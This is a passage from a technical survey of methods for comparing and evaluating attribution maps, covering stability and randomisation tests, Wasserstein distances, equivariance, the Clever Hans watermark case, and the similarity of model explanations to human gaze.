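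*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the weather and climate, adds a control that would help with all of these and gives a yes-or-no test the reference point it needs. Besides comparing a trained model's maps with those of random models, it compares the random models' maps with one another and compares the maps with the input. If the trained model's map is as similar to a random model's map as two random models' maps are to each other, the similarity probably comes from the input or the architecture.

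### Three measures of stability

In a stability test, high similarity counts in a method's favour, so the effect of noise is reversed. The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (April 2026) compares an image's map with the map of a rotated, shifted, brightened, noisy or compressed version, and keeps only pairs with the same predicted class. It reports SSIM, Spearman correlation and the overlap of the top 100 scores separately, so we can check whether they rank the methods the same way. The table shows the averages on ImageNet. GradientSHAP is closely related to Integrated Gradients but uses random sampling.

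| | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Spearman, ordinary | Top-100 overlap | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on all three measures, but LIME ranks last on SSIM, third on Spearman and second on top-100 overlap. LIME also ranks second on overlap for the other two datasets. However, it is only 0.01 ahead of Integrated Gradients on overlap, while it is 0.36 behind on SSIM. SSIM therefore accounts for nearly all of the 0.13 by which LIME trails Integrated Gradients in the composite score.

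LIME's second place may also be an artefact. LIME gives all the pixels in a patch the same score. Each of its roughly 100 patches covers about 500 pixels with three colour channels, so about 1,500 values can tie for first place. The program's method of breaking ties then determines which 100 of them count as the top.

The ordinary Spearman values in the table, obtained by undoing the suite's rescaling, change one of the paper's conclusions. The paper concludes from LIME's SSIM of 0.34 and Spearman score of 0.58 that its highlights move while their order of importance is comparatively well preserved. But a rescaled score of 0.58 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.16, so the order is not well preserved either.

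The suite also finds that rotations and shifts make explanations less stable than changes in brightness or added noise, with composite scores of 0.50 and 0.56. However, its formulas compare the maps without turning or shifting them back. Rotating an image by 15 degrees moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels. If the highlight correctly follows the object, all three measures count its movement as instability. The researchers know the angle, so they could avoid this by reversing the rotation before comparing the maps.

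Some of the numbers in the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* are inconsistent. According to its supplement, fewer than 0.1% of the ImageNet images kept their predicted class after a shift, a change in brightness or compression. That would be fewer than 40 of 40,000 images, yet the smallest number of pairs reported for any condition is 553. The supplement's averages for Grad-CAM on ImageNet are also at least 0.79 for each of the four networks, which doesn't fit the overall average of 0.72. The large difference in SSIM between LIME and the other methods would probably remain if these inconsistencies were resolved, but differences of a few hundredths might not.

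According to the suite's results, stability depends mainly on the attribution method and less on the network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026) shows why researchers still can't rank networks with a single method. Among three chest X-ray classifiers of similar accuracy, InceptionV3 looked the most stable with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 did with Grad-CAM++.

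### Would a Wasserstein distance escape the noise problem?

Switching to the Wasserstein distance would change the verdict in the randomisation test, because the noise argument depends on covariance and the Wasserstein distance doesn't. For example, two checkerboards with opposite colours share no bright pixels and have a Pearson correlation of −1, but the Wasserstein distance W₁ between them is 1, because moving each bright square one pixel turns one board into the other.

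Noise behaves similarly. Taking absolute values and dividing by the total gives two unrelated noise maps almost the same mass in every larger block of pixels, so most of the mass has to move only a short distance. The table gives W₁ for maps of 224 by 224 pixels, with a rough estimate for the noise.

| Maps compared | Pearson correlation | W₁ in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated noise maps | about 0 | about 1 |
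| Two single spikes, 60 pixels apart | about 0 | 60 |
| A spike in the centre and a noise map | about 0 | about 86 |

All three pairs are equally unrelated by Pearson correlation. The two noise maps are nearly identical under W₁, so a method that always returned noise would correctly fail the randomisation test. When both maps contain highlights and noise, the noise forms a shared background that reduces the measured movement of the highlights. A Wasserstein distance would therefore tend to understate how much noisy gradient maps depend on the weights, whereas SSIM overstates it.

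The same property is a fault in a stability test. A method that returned fresh noise for every input would look almost perfectly stable, because the distance would be about one pixel each time. SSIM and Spearman correlation would correctly give it a low score. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023) found that trivial methods such as Fake-CAM can also defeat an existing stability measure. Comparing each distance with the distance between maps of unrelated images would expose both noise and trivial maps, because the two distances would be about equally small.

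A Wasserstein distance also wouldn't settle the dispute about Integrated Gradients, because it can't use signed scores directly. With absolute values, the mass lies on the strokes of the digit for both the trained and the random network, so W₁ would be small and the method would probably fail again. Keeping only the positive scores would preserve some of the difference between the networks. In Sundararajan and Taly's examples, the trained network's scores cover whole strokes, while the random network's look disjointed. But all the mass would still lie within the digit, which is only about 20 pixels across, so even a complete reversal of the evidence could produce only a modest distance.

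## When does ignoring position hide what a model attends to?

Ignoring position hides a difference between two models when only the location of a highlight shows which evidence it marks. This is usually the case within a single photograph. If one model highlights a horse and the other highlights a watermark, a distance that ignores position and size treats the two highlights as equal when they have the same shape. Position is less informative across photographs because objects appear in different places. If researchers moved the object themselves, they can reverse the movement before comparing the maps and don't need an invariant distance.

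### Why Fel and colleagues compared maps only on the same image

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, wanted to know whether a network's explanations hold for many images. They decided against measuring the distance between the maps of different images of the same class, because objects change position, size and orientation from one photograph to the next. Two maps can mark the same feature, such as the black fur around a panda's eyes, on the left of one photograph and the right of another. Maps can also overlap when the features differ, for example when an eye in one photograph is at the same spot as a leaf in the other.

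Fel and colleagues therefore compared maps only for the same image and varied the network by training it on different parts of the data. With the image fixed, each pixel shows the same thing in both maps, so a pixel-wise measure makes sense. After trying six measures, including W₁, SSIM and L2, they chose 1 minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation. Oddly, the absolute value gives a map and its exact reverse a distance of zero. They call the choice of measure an open problem.

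An invariant distance only partly solves the problem of comparing different photographs. It matches distant highlights that mark the same feature, but it doesn't separate overlapping highlights that mark different features. It also adds false matches, because highlights no longer need to overlap to count as alike.

Even on a single image, two networks can highlight the same bird's head, one because of its colour and the other because of the shape of the beak. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for different bird species are almost identical, usually highlighting the head or upper body. *CRAFT* (2022) says that heatmaps reveal "where" a model looks but not "what" it sees there. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) makes the same criticism and instead computes attributions at a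 hidden layer, where the scores belong to learned features.

A distance between two heatmaps cannot recover information that the heatmaps leave out, such as what the model attends to. A person can work this out by looking at the part of the photograph under the highlight, but only if they know where the highlight is. A distance that ignores position also discards that location.

### The horse and the watermark

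Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found two real models that used different evidence for the same answer. A deep neural network and an older kind of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, both recognised horses very accurately in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photo collection. In one photograph, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

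Editing the photographs confirmed the difference. Removing the tag considerably lowered the Fisher vector classifier's horse score but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Suppose, to simplify, that both maps are evenly filled round blobs in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The horse blob is centred at (150, 110) with a root mean square radius of 30 pixels, and the tag blob is centred at (30, 20) with a radius of 10. The table shows the results of applying the steps that make W₂ ignore position and size.

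| | W₂ between the two maps |
|---|---|
| Maps as given | 151 pixels |
| After centring both | 20 pixels |
| After bringing both to the same size | about 0 |

The blobs don't overlap, so pixel-wise measures also report a complete mismatch. Only the invariant distance misses that the models use different evidence.

A distance can safely ignore a transformation only if it would not change the answer to the question being studied, so the same transformation can be safe to ignore in one study but not in another.

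| Question | Transformation | Safe to ignore? |
|---|---|---|
| Do two models use the same part of this photograph? | Shift | No |
| Does a model use the same part of a dog in two photographs? | Shift of the dog within the photograph | Yes |
| Does a model use the same part of a dog in two photographs? | Shift of the highlight from the dog's head to its tail | No |
| Does the model respond to a left-turn or a right-turn arrow? | Mirror reflection | No |

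The two rows about the dog show why a shift-invariant distance is too crude for comparing photographs. It ignores both the dog's movement and the highlight's movement on the dog, but the measure needs to ignore only the dog's movement.

#### Position helped to find the shortcut

Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the maps of many images to the same shape and size and then clusters them by similarity. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse images fell into four clusters: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in portrait photographs, and the tag in landscape photographs.

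A person would probably count the two tag groups as one strategy. Resizing the photographs to squares may have helped to split them, since it makes the tag wider and flatter in portrait photographs and narrower and taller in landscape ones. Because the resizing is known, a researcher could reverse it and compare the tags in their original proportions. Ignoring position altogether would risk merging the tag with the horse as well.

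Using SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which they had missed when inspecting heatmaps by eye. The network needs square images, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. A distance that ignored position would have left out the fact that the blue area was at the edge, which is an important part of the description.

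*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) extended SpRAy to ImageNet by ranking classes by how clearly their maps separate into clusters. But comparing maps by position doesn't find every shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels and that SpRAy often grouped images by an unintended feature. In tissue images from several hospitals, it picked out those with a black bar across part of the picture and missed the colour cast that was the actual shortcut. A colour cast covers the whole image, so it probably gives the maps no distinctive place to highlight.

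### Undoing a known transformation

If researchers transform an image themselves, they know exactly how the map should move. They can compute a map for the transformed image, reverse the transformation on that map, and compare the result with the original map. Writing *m*(*x*) for the map of image *x*, and *T* for the transformation, the distance is

*d*( *m*(*x*), *T*⁻¹*m*(*Tx*) )

where *d* can be any ordinary measure. Suppose *T* shifts a photograph 20 pixels to the right. If the highlight moves with the object, reversing the shift brings it back to its old place, and W₁ is zero. If it jumps 60 pixels to the left instead, reversing the shift leaves it 80 pixels from its old place, and W₁ is 80. A shift-invariant distance would be zero in both cases, because it accepts *any* shift and not just the one that the researcher applied.

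This procedure only tests whether an explanation moves with the image. A model can pass while relying on poor evidence, such as a watermark, because rotating the whole photograph also rotates the watermark.

#### Networks whose output cannot change

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, removed one source of ambiguity by using networks whose output stays exactly the same under a set *G* of transformations. Their equivariance score is

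(1/|*G*|) Σ *s*( *m*(*Tx*), *Tm*(*x*) )

where the sum runs over all transformations *T* in *G*, |*G*| is their number, and *s* is cosine similarity. They transform the old map instead of reversing the transformation on the new one, which gives the same result when *T* only rearranges pixels. For explanations that should not move at all, such as a list of the most influential training examples, they compare *m*(*Tx*) with *m*(*x*) directly and call the result invariance.

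Plain gradients are equivariant for such networks if *T* only rearranges pixels. The output for *Tx* always equals the output for *x*, so changing a pixel slightly has the same effect before and after *T* moves it, and its gradient moves with it. Integrated Gradients is also equivariant if *T* leaves the baseline unchanged, which is true of a black image but not of random noise.

The experiments on such networks covered heart recordings, molecules, 3D point clouds, film reviews and images of clothing, with 433 to 1,000 test examples for each. Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, which use random baselines, were not fully equivariant. Shifting one T-shirt image left the network's probability exactly the same but visibly changed the Gradient Shap map, so the explanation method must have caused the change in the map.

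Ordinary image networks are only approximately invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that training destroyed the equivariance of the gradients even in networks whose output stayed almost constant under rotations and reflections. A small ripple in the output is enough to cause this, since adding 0.01 × sin(100*x*) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore warn that a method that does well on an exactly invariant network may do badly on an approximately invariant one.

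#### Ordinary networks and everyday changes

In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen tested ordinary networks on 500 ImageNet photographs. They changed brightness, hue and saturation, which should not change the map. They also rotated, shifted and rescaled the photographs, which should transform the map in the same way. They compared the maps using Pearson correlation and the intersection of the top 1,000 pixels, counting only the area visible in both versions.

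For each type of change, they plotted the correlation against the strength of the change and measured the area under the curve. They divided this by the corresponding area for the predicted probability of the class. A score below 1 is meant to show that the explanation was less stable than the prediction. The table gives some results for a ResNet-50 network, based on the 391 photographs it classified correctly.

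| | Hue | Rotation | Rescaling | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| LRP (the variant EpsilonPlusFlat) | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Every method was less stable under geometric changes than under a change of hue, even though the comparison already accounted for the geometric changes. Training the network with more varied images made almost no difference.

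The value 1 is not a natural dividing line, because a correlation of 0.8 and a probability of 0.8 don't represent equal stability. The ranking of the methods is more reliable, since all the scores in a column have the same denominator. But Pearson correlation favours smooth maps here too. Rotation and rescaling blend neighbouring pixels, so speckles in a gradient map no longer line up exactly after the reversal. A shift by whole pixels avoids blending, which may be why plain gradients score about twice as high for shifts. Computing W₁ after the reversal would help distinguish slightly misaligned speckles from highlights that moved to another object.

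Guided Backpropagation does well because its edge-like maps move with the picture regardless of what the network has learned. Tětková and Hansen also found that blacking out its top pixels lowered the class probability little compared with other methods. LRP did well on both tests.

### Requiring the map to change when the prediction does

An attribution method that always returned the same round blob in the centre of the image would pass every test with rotations, reflections and colour changes. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) therefore combine two requirements in *COSE*, consistency and sensitivity. Consistency is the average SSIM between the original and new maps for pairs with the same prediction, after reversing any geometric change. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM for pairs with different predictions. The prediction may differ because the image was changed or because one map comes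 from an earlier stage of the network's training.

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

COSE is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, so it is low if either value is low. The constant blob has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. Fresh noise for every image has a consistency near 0 and a sensitivity near 1, so its COSE is also near 0. COSE therefore avoids the noise problem of the randomisation test.

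Daroya and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on five datasets, using four network architectures with two kinds of training. Grad-CAM had the highest average score, 64.7%, followed by BlurIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, with 63.2%. Integrated Gradients scored 61.3%, LIME 60.1% and Grad-CAM++ 54.6%. All methods scored higher on average for transformers than for convolutional networks.

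These percentages are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Suppose a method's average SSIM is *c* whether or not the prediction changes, so the maps carry no information about the change. Its sensitivity is then 1 − *c*, and its COSE is 2*c*(1 − *c*), which is at most 50%. Grad-CAM scores only about 15 points above that limit. A method could also exceed 50% without being informative, because strong changes to an image tend to alter both the prediction and the map. Comparing pairs with equally strong changes would give a fairer baseline.

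The sensitivity requirement can also penalise a correct map. On the bird photographs in CUB200, Grad-CAM scored only 44.0% with ResNet-50, compared with 60.1% for Integrated Gradients. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's broad highlights miss the small differences between species. But if a network tells two species apart by head colour, the highlight should stay on the head when the prediction changes. A map that correctly shows where the evidence is would then look insensitive, because only the colour has changed.

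### When the model itself switches evidence

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, point out that flipping or rotating a photograph can lead a model to rely on a different region and still predict the same class. An explanation map that correctly shows this change fails the equivariance test because the model's evidence changed.

Jiao and colleagues treated this as a fault to correct in the model. They used an attribution method that searches for a small set of image regions sufficient to support the prediction. They then trained the network so that the same search on a transformed image would select the corresponding regions in the same order. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the overlap between the regions before and after a horizontal flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. With two older training methods that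 align gradient-based maps, the overlap was 0.14 and 0.13.

The attribution method was the same before and after training, so its design alone can't explain the low overlap at the start. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because the overlap score penalises large regions. In a separate experiment, the training reduced the highlighted area from 55% of the image to 31%, so the score may have risen partly because the regions became smaller. Average accuracy on transformed images also rose by a modest 0.55 percentage points for ResNet-50, which is some independent evidence that the network's behaviour improved.

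Building equivariance into an attribution method can hide a model's switches between objects. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, averages over slightly transformed copies of the input and keeps the part of the map that moves consistently with the image. This suppresses artefacts if the model's evidence stays on the same object. But if the model uses a cat's ears in half of the copies and a sofa in the others, undoing the transformations and averaging the maps gives a faint highlight on each, so the result doesn't show the switch. For explanations that should not change at all when the input is transformed, Crabbé and van der Schaar similarly argue that enforcing invariance by averaging only makes sense if the model is itself invariant.

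### Reporting the transformation separately

When the transformation is unknown, a researcher can still account for position without letting it dominate. The alignment steps produce a shift, a size ratio and an angle as well as the remaining distance, and the researcher can report all four instead of only the distance.

For W₂, the four numbers correspond to parts of the total. Let *s* be the distance between the centres of mass, *r* and *r*′ the root mean square radii, and *N* the distance after centring and size normalisation but before rotation. Then

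W₂² = *s*² + (*r*′ − *r*)² + *r* *r*′ *N*²

Rotating one map reduces *N* to the remaining shape difference *R*, so the last term splits into *r* *r*′(*N*² − *R*²) for rotation and *r* *r*′*R*² for shape. For the three-point maps A and B from the section on invariant distances, the shift of 20 pixels adds 400 to the squared distance, the size ratio of 2 adds 10, the rotation of 90 degrees adds 16 and shape adds 0. The total is 426, as found in that section.

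The next table compares the map of a model that uses only the horse with the maps of a model that uses only the watermark and a model that splits the mass equally between the horse and the watermark.

| Compared with the horse map | Watermark only | Horse and watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 150 pixels | 75 pixels |
| Size ratio | 0.33 | 2.6 |
| Angle | undefined | undefined |
| Remaining shape difference | about 0 | about 0.7 |

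The shape difference for the watermark is still zero, but a reader who also sees the 150-pixel shift would not conclude that the models use the same evidence. The angle is undefined because the horse blob is round.

This summary is misleading for the mixed map, where half of the evidence stayed on the horse and the other half is in the corner. The map's centre of mass lies halfway between the horse and the watermark, where there may be no highlight at all. The shift of 75 pixels and size ratio of 2.6 make it look as if the highlight moved and grew. The shape difference of 0.7 is a sign that these numbers should not be read literally. The transport plan is more informative in such cases because it shows mass going to two separate places.

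The shift between maps of different photographs is more useful after subtracting the object's movement, which a researcher can take from annotated outlines. Suppose the horse is 60 pixels further to the right in the second photograph. A highlight on the horse also moves about 60 pixels, so the remaining shift is near zero. A highlight on the watermark stays in place, which is a shift of 60 pixels relative to the horse. When a highlight doesn't move with the object, there is good reason to look for a clue attached to the image frame.

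Researchers using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance can often recover the alignment too. Vayer and colleagues cite a proof that, for patterns with the same number of dimensions, computing this distance is equivalent to realigning the patterns with a linear transformation and then computing a Wasserstein distance. *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (2023) describes a compromise called weak invariance, in which shifting one pattern adds the same constant to the cost of every transport plan. The matching therefore stays the same, but the distance still reflects the shift. The squared W₂ also has this property.

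### The same problem in comparing network representations

Researchers who compare the internal activations of two networks also have to decide which differences to ignore. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) describe each layer by a table with one row per example and one column per neuron, and ask which changes to the table should leave a similarity score unchanged.

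Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity score can become useless if it ignores every invertible linear transformation, meaning any reversible way of mixing the neurons. One proposal was to ignore these transformations because the next layer can undo the mixing, so the network's output need not change. But if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, and no example's activations are a linear combination of the others', mixing can turn its table of activations into that of any other such layer of the same width, so the score must be the same for all of them.

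Far weaker invariances are enough to make different attribution maps match, because many maps contain only one or two highlights. If a measure ignores shift and size, all evenly filled round highlights are identical. If it also ignores rotation, any two pairs of equally strong, point-like highlights match, even if one pair lies on a cat's eyes and the other on two logos in opposite corners. If it ignored uneven stretching as well, any three such highlights that form a triangle would match any other three that do.

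Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure that ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling of the activations. This measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarity of each pair of examples in one network with the similarity of the same pair in the other. It reliably matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, while canonical correlation analysis, which ignores a broader set of transformations, did not. *SEIS* (2026) instead scores invariance and equivariance separately when it measures how a network's representations respond to geometric transformations, much like reporting the shift between two maps separately from the difference in their shape.

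The case for invariance is stronger for neurons than for pixels. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change what it computes, so neuron 12 in one network has no special connection to neuron 12 in another. But pixel 12 shows the same part of the scene in two maps of the same photograph.

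## Do two models, or a model and a person, attend to the same things?

Researchers have used similarity scores to argue that separately trained networks rely on the same evidence, and that some architectures' explanation maps are closer to human attention than others'. Several of these claims hold under a second measure, but others don't. On chest X-rays, the architecture whose maps are closest to a radiologist's gaze by one measure shows no correlation with it by another. Changing the attribution method can also affect a score as much as changing the network.

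### Networks trained on different parts of one dataset

Fel and colleagues split each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, each on four of the parts. For every image, they compared the map of the network that had not seen it in training with the maps of the four that had. They separated the distances for pairs in which both networks classified the image correctly from those for pairs in which only one did.

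Mean generalisability (MeGe) uses the first group.

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance)

One measure is 1 if leaving an image out of the training data never changes its map. Relative consistency (ReCo) tests whether two networks' maps differ more when one network is wrong than when both are right, by finding the distance threshold that best separates the two cases.

ReCo = max ( share of both-correct pairs below the threshold + share of one-correct pairs above it − 1 )

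ReCo is 1 if the threshold separates the groups perfectly and about 0 if their distances are similar. The paper's formula divides by the total number of pairs on each side of the threshold, so one extreme pair could produce a high score. But the paper calls the result balanced accuracy, and its lowest scores suggest the program used the usual definition given here.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the class score changes.

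| Method | MeGe, ResNet-18 | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The MeGe values can't all be right as described. The distance is 1 minus the absolute Spearman correlation. This distance is never above 1, so MeGe can't fall below 0.5, but it is reported as 0.45 for gradient saliency, and as 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet. The published values must use a different distance or scaling, so only their order is informative.

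The same five ResNets produced all the values in the first two columns. The gap between 0.72 for Grad-CAM and 0.45 for gradient saliency therefore comes from the attribution methods and the measure, not from a difference in how much evidence the networks share.

Part of it probably comes from smoothness, because noise lowers the correlation between maps, as in the randomisation test. If independent pixel noise makes up 80% of each map's variance, a correlation of 0.8 between the broad patterns drops to 0.16. Averaging over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise variance to a sixteenth and raises the correlation to 0.64, without changing the evidence the networks use. Coarse maps also agree more by chance if the measure is the absolute correlation. Two unrelated maps have an average absolute correlation of about 0.2 if each has 16 independent cells, but 0.025 if each has 1,024 independent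 pixels, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has.

Smoothness alone can't produce a high ReCo. A method that always returns the same blob scores 0 on ReCo, as it does on COSE, even though its MeGe would be perfect. Grad-CAM++ shows a milder form of this pattern, ranking first on MeGe but third on ReCo.

Low resolution isn't necessary for a high ReCo either. The last column comes from 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does, which limits the size of the gradients. On these networks, gradient saliency scored 0.81 at full resolution and overtook Grad-CAM. They also had a different, much shallower architecture, so the gradient limit may not be the only reason. Still, the result suggests that gradient saliency did badly on the ResNets because of how their gradients behave, rather than because its maps are detailed.

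Fel and colleagues point out another artefact, which is that multiplying the gradient by the input gives both maps the outlines of the same picture. This raises MeGe from 0.45 to 0.55, while ReCo falls from 0.15 to 0.09.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained three copies of one network to recognise whether a person in a photograph is smiling. All three copies were 92% to 93% accurate. The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for each copy and compared the maps with outlines of the mouth, nose and other parts of the face.

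| Network | Highest point on the mouth | Highest point on the nose | Intersection over union, mouth | Intersection over union, nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 2% | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.2% | 54% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| C | 39% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Both measures link network A to the mouth and network B to the nose. They rank the two features differently for network C, but the differences there are small. The contrast between A and B therefore doesn't depend on which measure is used, and it can't come from the attribution method, which was the same for both. Covering the mouth in the photographs would show whether A's predictions get worse by more than B's.

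If copies of one network can differ this much, a difference between one ResNet and one transformer may not be due to their architectures.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) reports a subtler disagreement in a study of 10,000 logistic regression models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. For each of 100 ways of splitting the patients into training and test sets, Bensmail trained 100 models with different regularisation penalties, which keep the weights small, and explained them on the same 200 patients. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points.

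LIME explanations from a strongly and a weakly regularised model had an average cosine similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.95 between two strongly regularised models and 0.88 between two weakly regularised ones. The top-50 lists for the strongest and weakest penalties had a Jaccard index of 0.505, so they shared about 34 genes, whereas two random lists of 50 would share two or three.

Whether this counts as agreement depends on the use. The models clearly rely on much of the same signal, but someone publishing the top 50 genes as candidate markers would publish a different list depending on which model they used. Some of the difference is systematic rather than random reshuffling around rank 50, since HMGCS2 made the strongly regularised models' list in 73 of the 100 splits and the weakly regularised models' list in none.

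Changing the attribution method undermines the stronger claim that the models fall into a definite number of groups with different explanations. LIME gave two groups in every split, while SHAP gave three groups in 56 splits, two in 19 and four or more in 25. Bensmail therefore does not give a number of groups and instead describes a gradual change as the penalty varies.

Averaging the explanations doesn't settle which genes matter. When simulated researchers averaged over a range of penalties, the averaged list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the list from the closest single model. The closest model depended mostly on where the researcher had centred the range (Spearman correlation 0.92).

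### Networks and human gaze

Stefani and colleagues compared human gaze with the maps of a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, which reads image patches in sequence while updating an internal state. They applied the four normalisation steps described earlier, then scored each pair of maps using Pearson correlation, a similarity based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and chi-square similarity.

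chi-square similarity = 1 − Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² / (*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)

This similarity score is 1 for identical maps and −1 for maps that share no mass. The table gives the averages for test images. Score-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but weights the activation grids by how the class score responds to masked copies of the image. The transformer and Mamba each had their own variant of LRP.

| Images | Network | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-square | Pearson |
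|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Birds | Transformer | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Mamba | 0.34 | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| Faces | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Faces | Transformer | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Mamba | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.11 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
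| X-rays | Transformer | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| X-rays | Transformer, pre-trained layers frozen | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| X-rays | Mamba | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 |

For birds and faces, the ResNet is closest to people and Mamba is furthest away on all three measures. For X-rays, Mamba is closest on two measures, but its maps have no correlation with the radiologist's gaze on the third, Pearson correlation. On that measure, the ResNet is closest with Score-CAM but marginally behind the transformer with Grad-CAM.

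A small calculation casts doubt on Stefani and colleagues' conclusion that Mamba finds the right region of the X-ray but not the right strengths within it. Suppose two maps cover the same half of an image and are zero elsewhere, and their scores within that half are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 35% of the average. Their chi-square similarity is about 0.87, the same as Mamba's, but their Pearson correlation is about 0.8, because both maps are high in one half and zero in the other. If the unrelated scores cover the whole image instead, the chi-square similarity is still 0.87 but the correlation is 0.

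Mamba's near-zero correlation is therefore evidence that its map and the gaze map do not highlight the same region of the X-ray. Its high scores probably arise because both maps spread mass widely over the image, which is the shared-background problem again. Scoring a uniform map against the gaze data would show how large this effect is. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of Mamba's X-ray maps as extremely localised, because a localised map should score badly against widely spread gaze.

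The Jensen-Shannon scores also don't fit the paper's formula, which is 1 minus the divergence in base-2 logarithms. That formula always gives a score at least halfway between the chi-square similarity and 1. Mamba's X-ray maps should therefore score at least 0.93, but the paper reports 0.82. The published scores are consistent with 1 minus the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms, and a common Python function returns that square root by default. For a single image, this doesn't change which of two maps is closer to the gaze map, but the scores aren't comparable with values from the stated formula.

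Another conclusion about X-rays depends on the measure used. Stefani and colleagues say that freezing the transformer's pre-trained layers improves its explanations, citing a rise in the Jensen-Shannon score from 0.48 to 0.65, but Pearson correlation falls from 0.16 to −0.04.

The same conflict appears when the networks are compared with one another on X-rays. By Jensen-Shannon, the ResNet and Mamba are the most similar pair, at 0.54 against 0.39 for each of the other pairs. By Pearson correlation, the ResNet and the transformer are the most similar, at 0.22, and the other pairs are close to zero.

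Even when the measures agree, a model and a person may be attending to different things. On faces, the ResNet's maps correlate with human gaze at 0.68, but in the paper's examples people look mainly at the nose and around the eyes, while the ResNet's maps emphasise the mouth and cheeks. Both maps cover the middle of a centred face, which may account for much of the correlation. The people were also viewing the faces freely, while the network was classifying expressions, so there is no particular reason to expect both to rely on the same evidence.

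Comparing one person's gaze with that of others viewing the same face would show how high a score to expect. Using gaze recorded for a different face would show how much of the score comes from the layout that faces share. A single radiologist supplied all the gaze data for the X-rays, so the data can't show how much two radiologists would differ.

### Words and parts of a language model

For text, which has no image plane, researchers can compare two models' scores for the same words. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, using models that translate building regulations into Python scripts. They deleted one word at a time from a regulation and measured the change in the log probability of the target script. A word's score was positive if its presence raised the probability and negative if it lowered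 it.

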